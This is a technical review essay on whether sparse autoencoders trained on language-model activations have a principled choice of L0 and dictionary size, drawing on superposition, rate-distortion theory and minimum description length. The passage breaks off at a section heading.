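# Is there a principled sparsity level for decomposing neural representations?

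## What a sparse autoencoder does and what must be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained networks by studying their internal parts. Researchers must choose how long the list is and how many directions the SAE may use for each state. Different choices produce different lists, and it is an open question whether there is a more principled basis for choosing than habit and computing budget.

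### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector for each token, called an activation, that is often thousands of numbers long. Image models hold similar vectors for patches of a picture. One way to interpret an activation is to examine each coordinate separately. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, researchers call the coordinates neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these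 are called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than the activation has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. A feature here means a property that the network represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four of them, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.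 At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, so a readout of one feature also picks up some of its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which shows why this interference can be low. Two features, each on or off, share a single number equal to the first minus the second. The number is 1 if only the first is on and −1 if only the second is. A readout that takes positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are on, because the number is then 0, the same as when both are off. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently, that happens once in ten thousand inputs on average, and the readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. Larger spaces have room for far more features because,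 although only *n* directions in *n* dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features in perpendicular directions, each 45 degrees from the neuron axes, make both neurons polysemantic even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues ruled out superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. They still got polysemantic neurons, because the model predicted text better when a neuron covered several features ambiguously than when it covered one cleanly. Readable results from an SAE do not prove superposition either, because methods of this kind can find interpretable features where there is none (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

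All of this takes for granted that features are directions. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation *x* is approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + \dots + f_M v_M,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i* and $f_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples, among them language models that lay out the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and most SAE work simply assumes it. Much also hangs on what one takes the features to be. Lee and colleagues recount the case of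 a network trained on games of Othello, where a linear readout of "white stone or black stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy and a linear readout of "my stone or yours" reached 99%.

The number of features that a set of neurons can store depends on how the features must be decoded. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider inputs on which at most *k* of *m* features are active. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of neurons proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. If a fixed linear readout must recover every feature, the number of neurons has to grow almost as fast as the square of *k*. In both cases the neurons can store exponentially many features if few are active together, and the same sparsity may make it possible to recover them.

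### Encoder, decoder and loss

The problem of finding the directions from unlabeled data predates language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996), Olshausen and Field used an algorithm to learn a code for natural images in which few elements are active at a time. Each learned element covered a small area at one orientation and one spatial scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they studied codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, so the elements necessarily overlap. An SAE applies the same idea to activations.

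It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a longer vector *a*, and the decoder turns *a* back into an approximation of *x*:

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of *a* belongs to one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. The function σ sets most entries to zero. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, given by the decoder matrix, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. A latent is a guess at a feature, and the guess may be wrong, so the two words need to stay apart. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to make a loss small:

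$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(a).$$

The first term, the distortion, is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty *S*, weighted by the coefficient λ. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. Stronger encoders exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

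In a small example, the activation is *x* = (3, 4, 2), the offsets are zero, and the dictionary has five directions of length one: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dictionary size is five for every input. Here are three possible codes for *x*.

| Values of the five latents | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
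| 3, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | (3, 4, 2) | 0 | 100% |
| 0, 0, 2, 5, 0 | 2 | (3, 4, 2) | 0 | 100% |
| 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 1 | (3, 4, 0) | 4 | 86% |

L0 is the number of active latents, averaged over many inputs, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Variance explained is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. If the mean is zero, that baseline error is 9 + 16 + 4 = 29, and the variance explained in the last row is 1 − 4/29.

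Now let the penalty add λ to the loss for every active latent. The two-latent code has the lowest loss when λ is below 4, and the one-latent code has the lowest loss when λ is between 4 and 25. Above 25, the loss is lowest with every latent off, which leaves an error of 29. The best code therefore depends on λ, even for the same activation. The first two rows show a worse problem. The fourth direction is a blend of the first two, so if the network has separate features along the first and second directions that happen to occur together here, the sparser code has merged them, but if it has a single feature along the fourth direction, the longer code has split it. Both codes reconstruct *x* equally well, so the error can't distinguish between these cases.

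### Setting L0 and dictionary size

Small adjustments to an SAE leave the number of active latents unchanged, so ordinary gradient training can't reduce that number directly. SAE designs differ mainly in how they handle this problem. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, so raising λ lowers L0 indirectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK SAE, which keeps the *k* largest latents for each input and zeroes the rest, so L0 equals *k*. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the *n* × *k* largest values across a batch of *n* inputs, so only the average L0 is fixed. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold below which it stays off. Training penalizes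 L0 itself, using estimated gradients, so λ again controls L0 indirectly.

The L1 penalty grows with a latent's value, so it shrinks the values of latents that should be active. In the one-latent code above, an L1 penalty of 1 per unit makes 4.5 the best value for the fourth latent, although 5 gives a better reconstruction. TopK avoids this shrinkage but uses the same number of latents on every token, regardless of how much there is to describe. When Bussmann and colleagues relaxed this constraint, their SAE used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. None of these designs determines L0 on its own, so someone must choose *k* or λ.

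In all of them, the researcher chooses the dictionary size directly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4. Published collections leave the choice to the user. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five of Google's Gemma 3 models. In the loading example on the model card of Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the user specifies an SAE by layer, width (another word for dictionary size) and L0, as in "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small". The collection also includes transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. For tracing computations through a model with transcoders, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests that users may prefer a width of 16,000 to one of 262,000 because the smaller width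 needs less computation.

### Three meanings of "principled"

People who ask for a principled choice of L0 or dictionary size can want any of three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

They may want recovery, meaning the setting at which the latents match features that are really there. On this view, a wrong L0 is a factual mistake, like a wrong count of planets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) take this view in *Sparse but Wrong*, writing that L0 "must be set correctly to train SAEs with correct features". The strongest theoretical support comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* out of *M* feature directions, that small groups of directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the inputs richly cover every combination of *K* features. Under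 those conditions, they prove that no comparably well-behaved dictionary can reproduce the activations with fewer than *K* latents at a time, and that one with fewer than *M* directions must use at least 2*K* latents on some input. There would then be a right dictionary, with a right size and sparsity. But the theorem assumes a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, and Peng and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that real networks satisfy it.

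Others want a setting that is optimal under a stated criterion, such as the fewest bits needed to send the activations to someone who does not have them. This approach does not assume that true features exist, since a shortest code can exist for any data, but it does require a criterion worth optimizing. Reconstruction error and L0 together are not enough. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an SAE with an infinitely large dictionary and one active latent per input, which can give every possible activation its own latent. It would have zero error and an L0 of one without explaining anything about the activations. The natural fix is to count information more fully, which Bricken and colleagues tried early on. They looked for the SAE that minimized the total information of autoencoder and data, but stopped using this measure as a guide because it did not generally track how interpretable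 the latents seemed. Runs with low error and an L0 in the hundreds could score better on it than much sparser ones.

Finally, a setting may be the best one for a purpose. The most common purpose in this literature is sparse probing, which means predicting a labelled concept from only a few units. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed it for neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they trained linear classifiers that could use at most a fixed number of neurons to detect, say, whether a text is Python code. With an SAE, the classifier uses latents instead. (Papers write *k* for the number of latents the classifier may use, which is unrelated to the *k* of TopK.) A good score means that the concept is concentrated in a few latents rather than spread over hundreds.

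The best L0 depends on what the SAE is for. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. It also made single latents better at detecting known concepts, up to a point; with L0 at 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activations in GPT-2 small, the detection scores got worse again. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, probed Gemma-2-9B on 113 datasets and found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes and that dictionary size mattered little. However, adding SAE probes to a toolkit of ordinary methods made its average performance slightly worse, which casts doubt on using SAEs for probing at all.

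Evidence for one of the three meanings can also support another, though less strongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their claim about recovery partly by showing that the L0 they identify for Gemma-2-2b coincides with the best sparse probing performance. Probing performance measures usefulness for a purpose, so it is evidence of recovery only if the concepts people chose to label are among the features the network has. Gao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own probing scores rest on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

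## Rate-distortion theory gives a curve, not a point on it

Choosing an optimal L0 or dictionary size requires a criterion to optimize, and information theory is the obvious place to look for one. An SAE replaces an activation with a shorter, slightly inaccurate description, much as a JPEG does with a photograph. Claude Shannon worked out the limits of this kind of lossy compression in 1959.

### The fewest bits for a given error

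Shannon's rate-distortion function is

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})]\,\le\, D} I(x;\hat{x}).$$

Here $d(x,\hat{x})$ measures distortion, which is how far an approximation $\hat{x}$ lies from the original *x*, and *D* is the limit on average distortion. The mutual information $I(x;\hat{x})$ is the number of bits the approximation carries about the original. The minimum is over all ways of producing approximations that stay within the limit, so *R*(*D*) is the fewest bits per activation that can keep the average distortion at or below *D*.

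The simplest case is a single number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, with squared error as the distortion. Then *R*(*D*) = ½ log₂(1/*D*) for any *D* up to 1. An average error of 1/4 requires one bit, 1/16 requires two and 1/64 requires three. Each further bit divides the error by four, and the curve has no kink that would be a natural place to stop.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, apply this to SAEs by imagining a sender and a receiver who both already have the trained SAE. The sender encodes an activation and transmits only the code, which the receiver decodes. L0 takes the place of the rate, and mean squared error is the distortion. The dictionary adds nothing to the rate because both sides already have it. Mencattini et al. also argue that polysemanticity should be a third quantity alongside rate and distortion.

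### The sparsity coefficient as an exchange rate

The SAE loss adds two quantities in different units, squared error and sparsity, so the coefficient λ has to convert between them. If the penalty is on L0, one more active latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. In the earlier example with *x* = (3, 4, 2), the best code changed at λ = 25 and λ = 4 because the first latent lowered the error by 25 and the second by 4.

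On a smooth curve, minimizing *D* + λ*R* picks the point where one more bit would remove exactly λ of distortion. For the bell curve, that happens at *D* ≈ 0.72λ. A λ of 0.1 gives an error of 0.072 at 1.9 bits, and a λ of 0.01 gives 0.0072 at 3.6 bits. Both are optimal. Shannon's curve is convex, so every point on it is the best one for some exchange rate, and nothing in the theory favours one exchange rate over another. (For real SAEs, the best achievable trade-off between L0 and error need not be convex. Where it isn't, no λ reaches some of the points.)

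A researcher can convert an SAE's squared error into bits, the same unit as the rate, but must then choose a noise variance instead of λ. Variational autoencoders, a family of generative models whose loss also adds a distortion and a rate, measure both terms as information because their distortion is a negative log-probability. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) explains that their standard loss weights the two equally and so targets the point where the curve has slope 1. But squared error becomes a negative log-probability only under an assumption about noise. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) notes that the two match, up to a scale factor, if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, and that variance sets the scale.

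A given λ also has different effects in different parts of a model. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal research notes, recommends 5 as a reasonable default λ for an L1 penalty. Anthropic first rescaled the activations so that the same λ would have the same effect in models of different sizes. The notes give results for dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on two MLPs (the feed-forward parts of a model's layers) and on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to).

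| Source of the activations | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | L0 100, error 3.1% | L0 39, error 6.6% | L0 20, error 13.1% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | L0 264, error 6.8% | L0 70, error 12.5% | L0 26, error 18.5% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | L0 82, error 9.5% | L0 33, error 16.3% | L0 9, error 25.5% |

Even after the rescaling, a λ of 5 gives an L0 anywhere from 33 to 70. We can't use the training loss to choose between the columns either. Each λ defines a different loss, and Anthropic points out that losses with different coefficients are not comparable.

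### How many bits is an active latent?

L0 is the number of active latents, whereas the rate is the number of bits needed to send the code, which must identify the active latents and give their values. If 10 of 1,000 latents are active, there are C(1000, 10) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, so identifying one takes log₂ C(1000, 10) ≈ 78 bits. Identifying 10 active latents out of a million takes about 178 bits, while identifying 20 out of 1,000 takes about 138, so a code with a lower L0 can require more bits. Each doubling of the dictionary adds about one bit per active latent.

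Counting bits helps rule out the degenerate SAE that Gao and colleagues described, which reaches an L0 of 1 with an infinitely large dictionary. Specifying which of *M* latents is active takes log₂ *M* bits, which grows without limit as *M* increases.

The formula is still only an approximation, because it treats every set of latents as equally likely. If some latents are active far more often than others, or tend to appear together, a code that gives the common sets shorter names brings the average below 78 bits. The formula also leaves out the latents' values, and the number of bits those need depends on how finely they are rounded. For a vision model, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller code that also counts the bits for the values, the leftover error and the dictionary. It describes the bits for naming the active units as the largest of the four terms.

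L0 can also be unstable in practice. Anthropic found cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents lowered L0 by 30% but changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%. L1 is more stable, but it is also a flawed measure of rate because it depends on how the latents are scaled. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Anthropic fixed this by multiplying each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

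### Why reconstruction ranks nothing

Reconstruction error alone can't select a dictionary size or L0, because the lowest error an SAE can achieve never rises as either increases. A dictionary of 2,000 latents can contain any dictionary of 1,000 and leave the rest unused, and a code allowed 20 active latents can use only 10. Fel and colleagues found that the share of variance explained on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, rose steadily with both dictionary size and L0. They concluded that they needed some outside criterion to compare their methods.

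Trained SAEs don't always reach the best achievable error. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On the attention output of one early layer, the larger SAE reconstructed unusually poorly at both L0 values they tried. They suggest that the extra latents mostly made the SAE harder to train there. Such an exception reflects how well the optimizer worked and is not evidence that the smaller SAE is the right size.

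Gao and colleagues measured how fast the error falls. For TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4, they fitted the normalized squared error as a function of the dictionary size *n* and the number of active latents *k*:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term is error that remains however large the dictionary gets. Gao and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure. The fit applies only when *k* is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the dimension of the activations. Within that range, and for dictionaries of more than about 500 latents, the predicted error falls as either *n* or *k* grows, so the formula has no minimum that could serve as a recommended setting.

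It does show how much the measure of rate matters. With 131,072 latents and *k* = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42. Either enlarging the dictionary to 16 million latents or raising *k* to 256 brings this down to about 0.30. Measured by L0, the larger dictionary has one eighth the rate of the larger *k*. Measured by the bits needed to name the active latents, it has about a quarter of the rate, at roughly 650 bits against 2,670. The larger dictionary has the lower rate by both measures, partly because neither counts the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in training. Enlarging the dictionary loosens the bottleneck, which makes a lower error easier to reach, and they call choosing SAEs by the best error for a given amount of computation "arguably unprincipled".

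### How laboratories have chosen

According to Anthropic's notes from 2024, the team used scaling laws to divide a computing budget between more latents and more training steps for a given λ. Once λ is fixed, the budget therefore determines dictionary size. The team chose the values of λ that gave the most useful results in later interpretability work. The team also noted that loss and usefulness are imperfectly related and may diverge at larger scales.

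Since then, researchers have tended to specify L0 and let λ follow. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses synthetic data, gives the reason: the relation between λ and L0 is nonlinear and differs from model to model. Its software adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a preset target. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one that is smallest at a target $L_0^\star$:

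$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\lVert a\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2,$$

where $\lVert a\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. This is no longer an exchange rate in the ordinary sense. Below the target, the penalty pays the SAE to use more latents, whether or not they reduce the error.

The L0 targets are round numbers. McDougall and colleagues used 10, 50 and 150 at four layers of each model, with up to a million latents, and 10 and 100 in the sets covering every layer. For most tasks, Google's model card recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 and a dictionary of 64,000 or 256,000 latents, but adds that the best L0 may depend on the use. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses 50 and 100 for models whose activations have from 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions. For another version of one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues chose 80 and 160. In robotics, *Detecting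 and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes choosing the λ that brought L0 closest to 50, except in one network, where the target was about 80 and λ had to differ between layers.

These numbers may work well. But McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and without one it is hard to show that 50 is better than 30 or 100.

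### Which distortion, and how much of it

Rate-distortion theory requires the user to choose a measure of distortion and a tolerance. Squared error is the usual measure because it is easy to compute and to train on. It weights every direction in activation space equally, but the network's later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. The main alternative is to replace the activation with its reconstruction as the network runs and measure how much the output changes.

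How much the same latents matter can depend on whether we measure squared error or the change in the model's output. He et al. found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained but generally helped the language model keep its performance when it ran on the reconstructions. McDougall et al. found a similar mismatch between parts of a network. The share of variance left unexplained was about the same for the residual stream, MLPs and attention, but errors in the residual stream did more damage to predictions. McDougall et al. also fine-tuned some of their SAEs on a mixture of squared error and change in output. This introduces another trade-off, because the user has to choose how much weight to give the second term.

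Measuring distortion by the model's output doesn't settle which scale to use either. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream activations at one layer with reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million latents. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% is the damage from setting the activations to zero and 100% is no damage. But zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the computation needed to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions, which was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

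Even plain squared error depends on which data are included. Qwen-Scope left out activations with very large norms but, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, did not specify the exact threshold. In one of the robot networks, every activation contained the same offset, which made up 88 to 95% of the activation's length. With the offset left in, no λ gave an L0 near 50.

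Fel and colleagues measured how much distortion is tolerable with an experiment that other researchers could copy. They rounded activations from DINOv3 to coarser and coarser values. At each step they computed R², the share of variance that survived the rounding, and gave the rounded activations to linear classifiers and predictors that they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. Image classification and segmentation (labelling the regions of an image) were almost unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

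This improves on picking a round number because it ties the tolerance to something measurable, but it gives the same activations at least two tolerances. An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained is accurate enough for classification but not for depth, and the 95% threshold is itself a choice. A single tolerance for a language model, which performs many tasks, would have to be set by the most demanding task or by some weighted average. Rounding may also be a poor substitute for SAE error, because it spreads small errors over the whole activation, while an SAE may omit one feature entirely. The two could have the same R² but very different effects on a task that depends on the missing feature.

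### Superposition as lossy compression

So far only the SAE has been doing the compressing. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, treat the network being studied as a compressor too, which gives two rate-distortion problems, one inside the other:

$$R_{\text{network}}(D) = \min_{\text{task error}\,\le\, D} I(X;H), \qquad R_{\text{SAE}}(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2\,\le\, D} \mathbb{E}\lVert a\rVert_1.$$

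In the first problem, a layer with activations *H* has to pass on enough information about the input *X* for the network to do its task. The layer's *N* neurons limit how much it can carry, so if the best solution involves more than *N* features, superposition is the network's own form of lossy compression. In the second problem, the SAE describes those compressed activations at the lowest rate it can, with the L1 penalty as the rate. Distortion is lost task performance in the first problem and squared error in the second, and the derivation doesn't determine how much of either to allow.

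Bereska and colleagues use this picture to measure superposition. They add up each latent's values over a dataset and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent *i* a share $p_i$. The number of "effective features" is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four latents with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one has 97% of the total and the others 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. Ecologists use the same formula to count the effective number of species in a habitat, where a rare species adds little to the count. Dividing *F* by *N* gives the degree of superposition, and a ratio above 1 means that the layer carries more features than it could without interference. The ratio does not depend on L0. Two SAEs that spread their activity over the dictionary in the same proportions have the same *F*, even if one uses ten times as many latents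 per input as the other.

The measure works well where the answer is known. In 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons, values computed from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the models' weights. In small networks that reverse or sort short sequences, *F* fell with the number of neurons as Bereska and colleagues shrank the layer, and performance collapsed when the layer became too small. They think the networks can't use superposition on these tasks because the features are active too often. In one MLP layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, and the formula gave 5,600 effective features.

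Bereska and colleagues also found that training against adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes) does not always reduce superposition, which is surprising if superposition makes networks vulnerable to them. The effect depended on the task and the size of the network. The number of effective features as much as doubled on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten.

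The most relevant test for choosing a dictionary size comes from Bereska and colleagues, who compare it to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to report whether a selected group of four bits contained an odd number of ones, then fitted SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

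Bereska and colleagues interpret the plateau as the network's own structure and the continued growth as the SAE cutting single features into arbitrary pieces. This interpretation is plausible for a task this small, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. In a large language model, nobody knows the limit, and whether a plateau appears depends on the coefficient the researcher was trying to choose. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the counts only to compare networks analysed with identical SAE settings, because changing the settings shifts all the counts.

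## Minimum description length as a rule for choosing

The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the model that lets a sender transmit both the data and the model itself in the fewest bits. For an SAE, this total includes the code, the error and the dictionary, whereas a rate-distortion curve leaves out the dictionary and keeps the error on a separate axis. A larger dictionary saves bits by fitting the activations better but takes more bits to send. The total can therefore have a minimum, and the SAE at that minimum has a definite L0 and dictionary size.

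### Two-part codes

Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978 with a two-part code, in which the sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the help of that model. Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips, of which 900 came up heads. Without a model, they take 1,000 bits. If the sender first transmits the coin's bias, likely sequences can have shorter codes, and the flips take only about 469 bits. The bias takes another 5 or so, for a total of about 474, because *n* observations determine a number only well enough to justify about ½ log₂ *n* bits of precision. A model with one bias for the first 500 flips and another for the rest never fits worse, but it takes about 4 more bits to describe, so it is better only if the coin's bias changed enough to shorten the encoded flips by more than that.

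Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, used this idea to set both sparsity and dictionary size for images, which researchers usually tuned by hand. They cut grayscale photographs into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and wrote each patch as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, plus an error. The quantity to minimize was

$$L(\text{error}) + L(\text{weights}) + L(\text{dictionary}).$$

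If a patch uses *k* of the *p* patterns, its weights take log₂ *p* bits for the number *k*, log₂ C(*p*, *k*) bits to identify the patterns, one bit per sign, and additional bits for the sizes. The error takes more bits the less probable it is under an assumed distribution. Each pattern in the dictionary takes about ½ log₂ *n* bits per pixel, where *n* is the number of patches, plus a term that is smaller for smooth patterns. With 10,000 patches, the per-pixel term comes to about 425 bits for a 64-pixel pattern, so a pattern has to save at least that many bits over the whole dataset to be worth including.

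The algorithm then sets the sparsity separately for each patch. It starts with no patterns, adds whichever one shortens the description most, and stops when no addition shortens it further. To choose the dictionary size, Ramírez and Sapiro tried both growing a dictionary from nothing until the total description length rose and pruning rarely used patterns from a large one until the total stopped falling.

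The resulting descriptions were short, averaging 4.1 bits per pixel for new photographs, compared with 8 uncompressed. In removing noise from four standard test images, one version of the method came within 0.6 decibels of K-SVD, a leading method with several hand-tuned settings. But the method was much less convincing at choosing a dictionary size. For a single photograph of boats, pruning gave 170 patterns at 5.13 bits per pixel, growing gave 34 at 5.19, and a faster version of growing gave 20 at 5.22. The dictionary size varied more than eightfold while the description length varied by less than 2%. A minimum this flat is weak evidence for any particular size, and the result depended mostly on where the search began.

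Ramírez and Sapiro call their algorithms "parameter free", although they assume a known noise variance, round the weights to a fixed step of 16 and choose the patch width in advance. The description length they assigned to a pattern was also a matter of judgment. *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2010), a shorter first version of the work, used a formula that made the main term twice as large.

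Describing images doesn't require choosing an error tolerance, because each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255 and a description is exact once it is right to the nearest whole number. A computer stores activations at finite precision too, but that precision reflects the hardware, and nobody needs an explanation of the last digit, so a tolerance has to be chosen.

### From priors to penalties

The ideal code length for an outcome is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so an outcome with probability 1/8 gets a code of 3 bits. Choosing a code therefore means choosing a probability distribution. In the same way, a penalty on active latents, weighted by the sparsity coefficient λ, amounts to an assumption about how often latents are active.

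Fel and colleagues work this out for a "spike-and-slab" prior. With probability 1 − π a latent is exactly zero (the spike), and with probability π it takes a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between −*R* and *R* (the slab). Suppose the dictionary is fixed and each activation is the weighted sum of its active directions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The most probable code for an activation is then the one that minimizes

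$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a\rVert_0, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,2R\right).$$

(The proof covers units with several directions each, and this is the one-direction case.) The penalty is proportional to the noise variance but depends only weakly on the firing probability. If σ² = 0.1 and 2*R* = 10, λ is 0.69 for latents that fire 1% of the time and 0.92 for those that fire 0.1% of the time.

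The formula also contains a hidden choice of precision. It compares the probability of an exact zero with the probability *density* of a nonzero value, so the answer depends on the units in which we measure the latents. Rounding the values to steps of size *h* fixes this by replacing 2*R* with 2*R*/*h*, the number of values the receiver can tell apart:

$$\lambda = \sigma^2\left[\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \ln\frac{2R}{h}\right].$$

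The first logarithm is the extra code length needed to report that the latent is on rather than off, and the second is the code length needed to send its value. Apart from a constant factor, λ is the noise variance times the number of bits an active latent adds to the description.

A researcher who knows σ² and π therefore has a principled choice of λ. Researchers can estimate π by counting how often latents fire, and Ramírez and Sapiro did something similar as they encoded one patch after another. The noise variance σ² is harder to determine. A camera sensor adds measurable noise, but a network usually computes its activations from the input without any randomness. "Noise" here means the part of the activation that the researcher is willing to leave unexplained, so choosing σ² amounts to choosing the tolerance.

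The same approach extends to dictionary size. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, add a penalty for each dictionary element equal to its largest weight on any input, so an element that is never active adds nothing to the loss. Given 128 elements for patches of small photographs, their method used fewer than a tenth of them and still reconstructed the patches better than an L1 penalty alone. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the three terms of such a loss as the code lengths of the error, the weights and the elements in use.

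Zhao and colleagues also derive the two penalty weights from priors. They get 1.31 and 1.00, very close to the best values found by a grid search, 1.33 and 1.01. However, the derivation has two weaknesses. It sets the noise variance to 1 because the data are normalized, but normalizing fixes the variance of the data, not of the noise. Their prior on which elements are active also leads to a hard cap on each element's largest weight, rather than a penalty with a weight of 1.

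### The bounce

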